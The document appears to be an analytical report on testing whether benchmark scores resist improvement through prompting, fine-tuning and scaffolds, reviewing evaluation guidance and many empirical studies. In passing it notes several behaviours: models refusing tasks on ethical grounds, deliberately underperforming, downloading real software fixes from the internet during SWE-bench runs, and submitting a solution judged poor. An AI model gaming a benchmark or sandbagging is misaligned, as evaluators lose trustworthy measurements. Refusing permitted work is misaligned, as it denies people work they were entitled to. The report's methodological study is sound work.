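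"Spurious" failures, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have easy fixes that would work on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on this task but may hurt on others, for example when a model checks its steps so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every major type of failure or the five most important causes.

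Unlike the procedure above, METR's method lets evaluators repair spurious failures on the test set and rerun the tasks, or even count those runs as successes. This makes sense for estimating what other people could get out of the model with moderate effort, which is METR's purpose, but it doesn't suit a test of a resistance claim, because counting a refusal as a success raises the score without showing that the model can do the task. METR acknowledges that its method may overestimate the model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. A tester who wants to use these repairs could also apply them to the baseline, and report scores with and without them.

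Other parts of METR's guidelines carry over easily. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of overfitting. It also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to prove them wrong. That tests a resistance claim about as directly as possible. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

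The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes a checklist for its own researchers. They establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leakage between training and test data. They also share negative results with one another, partly to avoid repeating work. Reporting negative results matters even more for a resistance claim, because nobody can count the failures if people publish only their gains. The International Network adds that evaluators should record every setting they tried and discarded.

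These protocols give much more guidance on finding a gain than on showing that there is none, understandably, because they are mainly meant to keep evaluators from underestimating a model. A tester therefore has to use statistics to set the equivalence margin and the sample size. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments on its own draft guidance until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

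### Who can run the test

Changing the prompt or the scaffold requires only a customer's access to the model, the benchmark's questions and enough money for the tokens. Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a training service run by the company that owns it. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but the owner of a closed model decides which versions outsiders may train and which settings they may change. METR thinks it could probably improve its agents significantly further with access to weights or a more flexible training service. If fine-tuning fails to raise a closed model's score, the limits of the training service may therefore be part of the reason.

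A test is less credible if its sponsor has a stake in the result, particularly if the sponsor can decide whether to publish it. A benchmark's developer has a reason to hope that fine-tuning and prompting don't raise scores, and a company whose model scores badly has a reason to hope that they raise scores a lot. Public bodies are the obvious alternative sponsors. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. A program like this could also test resistance claims if it had a budget for elicitation.

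The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessors can complement internal testing but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. The Forum represents large AI developers, so this view is convenient for its members. But it's probably right about internal teams' knowledge. The people who trained a model often know best how to get good performance out of it, so an outside tester who finds no gain should at least ask them what they would have tried.

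### Private questions

The most useful held-out set is one that nobody outside the benchmark's team has seen, but outsiders then need the team's cooperation to test the claim that the benchmark resists fine-tuning and prompting.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a benchmark's content is private and its design is public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, while the design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their precedents include the SAT, an American college admission test whose publisher keeps live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and validation studies, and NIST's face recognition software tests, which use images that the vendors never see.

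They have good reasons for keeping the content secret. They cite a report that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. They also point out that secrecy is harder with AI models than with students. A closed model runs on its owner's computers, so even a single run of the test sends the owner every question, which the owner could log and later train on.

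Keeping benchmark questions secret also has drawbacks. Truong and colleagues worry that private firms could shape a benchmark to favor their clients if they build it, use it to evaluate models and also sell access or advice. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, object that private benchmarks make independent verification harder. This is a particular problem for resistance claims, because if only the developer can score a new scaffold on the private questions, the developer decides which attempts to refute the claim are tested.

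Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. The developer would run each question partway through a model and release the stored intermediate results instead of the text. Other models would receive a translated version of those results. The proposal depends largely on whether the translation works well enough to give the same scores. The format would also block fine-tuning on the released questions, which the researchers count as an advantage. This is a serious drawback for anyone testing whether fine-tuning raises the score, because they would have to write similar questions to train on. The format might rule out few-shot prompting too, since the stored results come from a run without the solved examples.

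A simpler arrangement would probably be enough for most tests. The developer publishes some of the questions, the outsider uses them to develop a prompt, scaffold or fine-tuned model, and a third party scores the frozen result once on the private questions. The data-science site Kaggle runs competitions similarly, with public feedback during development and a hidden set for the final ranking. The public questions have to resemble the private ones, or a gain may fail to carry over for reasons unrelated to resistance. This problem arises in the record of the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

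NIST suggests releasing transcripts, or data on a representative subset of tasks, while keeping a held-out test set. It cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, to show why transcripts help. When people discovered that models could exploit a project's version history, they could check how far this had affected the leaderboard because the logs were public.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice addresses several of these access problems, at least for the largest models. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing against them on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

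The safety chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools and extra computation when the model runs as methods of elicitation. These methods should minimize the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The elicitation has to match both what likely misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model, for instance with the same tools.

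Evaluators should also get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code says at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations, about the same as METR's month. It also calls for enough computing power for long runs and repeats.

Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them comparable access and resources. Companies may not store or analyze the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' test runs without permission. Following this rule removes much of the leakage that worries Truong and colleagues.

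The code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company that makes the model. This definition does not require independence from the benchmark's developer, who could therefore qualify as an external evaluator.

One of the two exemptions from external evaluation applies when a company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

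The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different risks and know of no relevant differences between the models. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". That last condition is close to an equivalence claim, but the code gives no number for the margin. Companies should also allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but they decide how wide. The comparison also depends on how well the tests elicit each model's capabilities, since two models with equal scores under ordinary prompts may differ after fine-tuning.

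## Experiments that change the prompt

Researchers can vary only the prompt by rewording the questions at random, which shows how fragile a score is, or by searching for the best prompt, which shows how far the score can rise. A claim that a benchmark resists prompting is mostly about how far scores can rise, so prompt search tests it more directly than random rewording does. A model that loses ten points when the questions are full of typos may still score no higher with a better prompt.

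### Rewording at random

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) altered the questions of eight public benchmarks in ways meant to leave the right answers unchanged. Six are multiple choice, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI). The other two test programming and school mathematics. The main models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, and six open Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

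Typos, missing words and stray spaces lowered every model's scores. The most harmful of these changes lowered average scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 6.5 points for Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and 7 to 9 for the open models. Adding five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt lowered Opus 4.5's scores by at most 1.9 points but Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered scores by about a point or less for Opus 4.5 and the open models.

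The typo test is harsh, since each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, but the questions remained answerable. A GPT-5 judge checked 2,400 of the questions most at risk and found only five that had lost essential information.

GPT-5's results look odd because putting spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points and paraphrasing lowered it by 4.6 to 5.7, while padding lowered it by less than one. The researchers ran each condition only once, so variation between runs may explain part of this.

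The largest gain from these changes is the more useful number for judging a resistance claim. Without solved examples in the prompt, no change raised any model's multiple-choice average by more than 3.3 points. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, adding text such as a persona or an emotional appeal raised Llama 3.3 70B from 53.8% to 65.6%. This large gain probably only made up for part of a poor baseline, since the same model scores 85.1% on GSM8K with the ordinary prompt of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework from Stanford.

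A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but the changes were usually small. Most alterations gave average rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, equivalent to two or three swaps of neighboring models, where one swap gives 0.94. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

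Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

where the first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty and the second how much the answer to one question changes with the wording. A question that the model gets right in 8 of 10 versions adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the average in the second term, and a question it always gets right adds nothing. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because with one run per version the researchers couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness.

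The total score may change little even when this share is high, because changes on different questions can cancel out. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest set, asking each question 100 times under each of four prompts. When the prompt began with "Please" instead of "I order you to", GPT-4o's accuracy rose by as much as 61 points on some questions and fell by as much as 63 on others. Its accuracy over the whole benchmark did not change significantly.

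Removing an instruction to give the answer in a set format reduced the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. But the share that GPT-4o got right in a majority of attempts fell by only 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 4.5. So the instruction seems to affect consistency more than whether the model can usually find the answer.

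Because there were only 198 questions, that interval is too wide to support a claim of equivalence within 3 points, even with 19,800 answers per prompt.

### How much of this comes from the scoring

If a scoring program misread one of GPT-4o's 100 answers to a question, that question would no longer count as right every time. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that a lot of reported prompt sensitivity comes from such rigid scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

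Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is a big effect, but some of the improvement may come from a change in how the model answered, not only in how its answers were read. The conventional multiple-choice method checked which option the model gave the highest probability. The judge instead graded a written response, in which the model could include an explanation before its answer.

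The argument is also weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the judge raised the ranking correlation for the same four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for all seven models, but adding three stronger models makes a ranking easier to reproduce. Gemma 2's average score was stable across the 12 templates, but when people graded its answers to 50 of these questions, it was right with every template or wrong with every template on just 52% of them.

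On MATH, a set of competition problems, conventional scoring already gave a correlation of 0.96. The scoring program could recognize equivalent formulas, so a well-designed scoring rule can work about as well as a judge.

Rigid scoring probably explains some of the worst results in *Brittlebench* too. Its scoring program accepted a multiple-choice answer only inside a special tag. With solved examples and quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, although guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. It could hardly have scored that low without omitting or breaking the tag. On the programming benchmark, models copied misspelled or split words from the prompt into their code, which then wouldn't run. Qwen 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, but this drop is weak evidence about its programming ability.

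But scoring can't explain all the results. GPT-4o apparently did worse on Musawi and Lu's ciphers because an instruction stopped it from working through the letters, and a better scoring program wouldn't have recovered answers the model never produced.

### Searching for a better prompt

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how much changing the prompt can raise scores. It compared HELM's usual prompt, which has no solved examples and doesn't ask for reasoning, with four alternatives on six models and seven benchmarks.

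One alternative only put HELM's instruction into a different template. Another used the same template and also asked the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The other two were automatic optimizers. BFRS tried 16 random selections of up to three solved examples, and MIPROv2 searched over instructions and examples together. Both optimizers used training and validation questions, but not the test questions.

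The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new template, 66.2% with an added instruction to reason, and 66.3% with the optimizers. That instruction, which anyone could write by hand, accounted for 4.8 of the 5.8 points gained. HELM's scoring was the same throughout, so a more lenient judge can't explain the gain.

The headline gain of 6 points comes from using the prompt that scored best for each model on the test questions, so part of it could be luck. This selection matters little here, because the plain step-by-step prompt gains 5.7 points without it. A larger concern is that each condition ran only once, so the results don't show how much an optimizer's prompt would vary if the search were repeated.

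The study also gives an outside measurement for MMLU-Pro, whose developers presented it as less sensitive to the prompt than MMLU. Aali and colleagues used 1,000 of its questions and found these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | HELM's prompt | New template | Template with reasoning | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
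| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 60.7 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| o3 Mini | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 62.7 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 41.7 | 66.2 | 68.6 |

Changing only the template moved scores by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Scores rose for three models and fell for the other three, and the average hardly changed. These results are fairly consistent with the developers' claim if it is only about wording. If the claim is that prompting can't raise the score, the experiments clearly contradict it, since asking for reasoning added 21 points to Qwen3 4B's score and 9 to Gemini's.

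An optimizer can also lower scores. With MIPROv2's prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, 8 points lower than with HELM's prompt. MIPROv2 had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions for this benchmark, although it is designed to use at least 200 examples.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even telling a model how to solve a puzzle didn't help it. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

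The researchers analyzed 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and gave the main models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, leaving most of their token budget unused. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with checkers, but the models failed at roughly the same size as before. The researchers concluded that models have trouble carrying out logical steps, since following a method should be easier than finding one.

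Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits largely to Anthropic's Claude Opus. He asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The full list would have taken about 330,000 tokens, at about 10 per move. Lawsen notes that he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test.

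This shows that the models could write the algorithm, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and writing a well-known program is a different task from making 32,767 correct moves. Lawsen's result may explain why the Apple researchers' prompt made no difference, at least on this puzzle, since it gave the models an algorithm they could already write.

Models may fail on longer puzzles because they have more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves the puzzle with 5 disks in 73% of attempts, with 8 disks in 8%, and with 10 disks almost never. Lawsen makes a similar calculation with tokens. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A constant error rate can't fully explain the results, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

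Lawsen's other explanation was that the models reached their token limit or stopped early, and he cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But he estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before 9. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models and found no truncated outputs. The token limit therefore seems an unlikely cause, though a model may still stop before reaching it.

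*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether answer length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position where the last answer had ended. Over 10 trials per setting, the model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so shorter answers evidently weren't enough to solve the problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from 4 disks onward because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

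Lawsen was right that another of the puzzles, River Crossing, included impossible cases. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple researchers had counted those cases as failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

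That doesn't account for all of the models' failures. Puzzles with many pairs are easy when the boat holds four, and Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

The Apple result holds up as a narrow finding that describing the method to the models didn't help them write out long move lists. It's poor evidence that no prompt could have helped, and a different output format led to a different conclusion about what the models knew.

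The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from a different reasoning task, in which researchers could vary the depth of the problems. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of 10 problems at a depth of 15 without tools and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6, but the accuracy of both fell sharply at much greater depths. When they could write and run code, they solved 44 of 46 and 49 of 50 completed problems, respectively, at a depth of 255. So newer models still seem to struggle with long chains of steps when they have to do all the work in text.

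### Whether prompt gains have shrunk

Asking for step-by-step reasoning seems to help less with models that already reason before they answer. In Aali and colleagues' study, that prompt added 1.8 points to the average score of o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, and between 4.6 and 11.2 points to the scores of the others. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, the prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 21.0% to 35.3% but left o3 Mini at about 34%. In Romanou and colleagues' study, Opus 4.5 gained only one point on unaltered questions, but it had little room to improve, going from 92% to 93%.

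How much a model gains from a changed prompt depends more on how it was trained than on its age. Qwen3 4B was the newest model in the HELM comparison but gained the most, because it was small and didn't reason unless prompted to.

The effect of prompting also depends on the task. Prompts that asked for reasoning helped most where a model had to calculate or work through several steps. They added little on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions where most models already scored above 85%. They also added little for most models on a test of spotting errors in clinical notes, where Aali and colleagues suspect the models lacked the knowledge. Rewording the prompt did little for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fluid simulations, where the model needed feedback on its errors.

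Reasoning models can still gain from a better prompt format. On GPQA, the new template alone raised o3 Mini from 57.6% to 66.6%, about as much as many non-reasoning models gained from being told to reason. It isn't clear why the template helped, but a tester who assumed that reasoning models don't need prompt changes would have missed those 9 points. o3 Mini dates from January 2025, so its results are only a rough guide to how much a prompt optimizer could raise the scores of today's frontier models.

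## Experiments that change the scaffold

Researchers have compared scaffolds mostly on frontier models from 2025 and 2026, and their results look contradictory. On software repair tasks, two very different scaffolds gave almost the same average score, but on questions that require web research, one model's score differed by up to 28 points depending on the scaffold.

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. At each step in METR's Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the best-rated action. In a planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are basically loops like ReAct,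 with much longer prompts and tools built for programming. Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search the code or plan.

### METR's check of its own benchmark

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It normally uses the ReAct or Triframe scaffold, and some readers suspected that commercial agents such as Claude Code and Codex would do much better because so much engineering has gone into them. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5.

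It judged the differences with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the original tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the GPT-5 results lean toward METR's own scaffold, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Claude Code's score was still rising as it neared its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million. In a preliminary measurement, the time horizon barely changed.

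METR was testing its own benchmark, and a clear win for Claude Code would have meant that METR's published time horizons were too low. But METR seems to have treated the commercial agents fairly. The researcher who ran the check looked for technical faults on tasks where those agents did unusually badly, and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

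A bigger problem is that finding no significant difference is much weaker than showing that the two scaffolds perform equally well. METR estimates Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks should be more precise than that, but the share of samples that each scaffold won doesn't show how large a difference the data could rule out. The check makes a very large advantage for Claude Code unlikely, but it could probably have missed an improvement of, say, 50%.

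METR also tested the commercial agents with little or no modification. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help even though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these agents interactively and can correct such mistakes. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could improve performance moderately, so the check doesn't show how well the best possible scaffold would perform.

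### Coding agents and the unchanged rerun

The best evidence of equivalence comes from Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and several open and low-cost models, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Each model worked in Claude Code, the open-source agent OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. They also reran models with nothing changed to see how much scores vary by chance.

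Rerunning the 45 hardest tasks with no changes gave a different result on a median of 13% of them. Switching scaffolds also changed the result on 13%, and switching models changed it on 26%.

Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. Averaged over these models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, although Liu and Han reported the narrowest of three margins that fit the data instead of committing to one beforehand. For individual models, they could bound eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds within 5 points.

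With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds. The likely reason is that when a response hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode doesn't. OpenCode lost 33 attempts this way. With a higher limit, its successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

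With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks over two runs. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

This is good evidence that choosing between decent general-purpose scaffolds makes little difference on software repairs. It's weaker evidence that SWE-bench Verified resists elicitation, because nobody had built any of the three scaffolds specifically to raise its scores.

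Without reruns, a small experiment can make a scaffold look more important than it is. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 points, but that was only four of the test's 15 tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no changes moved its score from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the success rates were 48%, 50% and 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, they were 38%, 46% and 46%. The 8-point gap has a 95% interval from 0 to 18, so the study can't show that the scaffolds are equivalent. (The paper's breakdown of failures also lists slightly fewer solved tasks than these percentages imply.)

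The scaffolds differed far more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest of the three. Part of that gap is probably due to differences in how tokens were counted. The reported figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, against more than 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so 750 looks too low to be a full count. Vats and Golev also list token accounting among the likely causes.

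Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its own token counts and found smaller differences. Depending on the model and tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% more and about four times as much as the cheapest. A benchmark's score may therefore be fairly stable even though the cost of reaching it varies considerably.

### Unequal tools in the GAIA study

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences. GAIA consists of general questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace registered his predictions in advance, then tested five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were ReAct, a planner with an executor, and a planner-actor-rater design in which the rater reviews progress.

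On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, the 28-point gap that Starace reports as his main result. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
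| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Anthropic's three models matched the prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where the strongest of the three had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 had small gaps at both levels, so these results don't establish that stronger models generally depend more on the scaffold.

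These figures leave out attempts interrupted by an error in Anthropic's web-fetching service. The error mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, and counting the interrupted attempts as wrong answers would halve Opus's gap to 14 points. Neither treatment is quite right, because an interruption isn't evidence that the model would have failed, but the interrupted questions may have been harder than average. If Opus had succeeded on 56% of the interrupted attempts, matching its score with ReAct, the gap would be about 23 points.

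The difference in tools is a more serious problem. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for the planner with an executor, perhaps because the browser was slow to use. The two planning scaffolds also helped Opus by similar amounts, so the search tool they shared may account for much of the gain.

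The planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is a better test of the scaffold's structure. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 75% with planner-actor-rater and 86% with the planner and executor. But on the easier questions, Haiku scored 23% with the planner and executor, clearly worse than with either alternative. Structure alone can apparently change a score by 10 points or more, but the best structure depends on the model.

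Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, a departure from his registered plan. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the reasoning it would otherwise do. If so, the gaps would shrink with reasoning on, much as instructions to think step by step added little for o3 Mini. The prediction about stronger models failed, but it might not fail for the same models with reasoning on.

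Although 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished, half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete. The study also used GAIA's public questions and never made the planned submission to the private test. When questions are public, a scaffold with web access may help a model find the answer instead of working it out. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs after the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real software fix from the internet in 71% of attempts. A similar leak on GAIA would favor the scaffolds with a search tool.

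### Extra attempts and benchmark-specific tuning

Some large gains come partly from giving a model more attempts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and got about 33%. The highest-scoring scaffold for the same model on the public leaderboard got 62.2%.

That wasn't a controlled experiment. The simple scaffold had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds often use more computation and have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The 29-point difference therefore combines the effects of better design, a larger budget and knowledge of the benchmark. Liu and Han's scaffolds differed much less in these respects, and they used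 newer models, which probably helps explain why they found such small differences on the same benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026 with little elicitation and with the best available. The forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The researchers attribute the smaller gap on Cybench mainly to people having put less work into it. A developer could easily mistake the effect of this lack of work for resistance to elicitation.

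Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated the effects of better scaffold design from those of extra attempts. They studied automatic scaffold evolution, in which an AI agent reads the records of earlier runs, rewrites the scaffold and tries again. They compared evolution on a budget of five rounds with five attempts using the original scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

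A single attempt succeeded 67.6% of the time on average with the original scaffold and 69.7% of the time with the evolved one. Rewriting the scaffold helped less than making more attempts with the original. Making five attempts and using the benchmark's own tests to pick a successful one raised the original scaffold's success rate to 82.0%. Evolution reached 79.0%, even when a task counted as solved if any of the five rounds solved it.

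Using test results to choose an answer makes a benchmark score unfair, so the researchers also ran the comparison without using those results. The original scaffold scored 68.2% on average. Letting each model choose the best of its own five attempts raised the average to 72.3%, while evolution lowered it to 67.4%.

Wang and colleagues then evolved the scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. This is the right kind of test for a claim that scaffold gains don't carry over, but it's too small to rule out a useful gain. Liu and Han calculate that a single pair of runs on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Wang and colleagues averaged two runs, which helps somewhat.

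### Weak baselines

A scaffold can also look impressive because the baseline was poor. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, mostly because the minimal setup wasn't working properly.

An older example is *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organization Palisade Research. It reported 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported 29%, and Abramovich and colleagues 72%.

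Those percentages aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 puzzles, and Abramovich and colleagues used all 100. Palisade dropped 15, mostly because they depended on unavailable websites or on images, and solved 81 of the other 85, allowing up to five attempts at each. If Abramovich and colleagues had counted only those 85 puzzles, their score would have been between 67% and 85%.

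Palisade also ran several models and scaffolds on the same 85 puzzles, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a newer model from that of the scaffold:

| Model | Scaffold | Attempts per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 5 | 78 |
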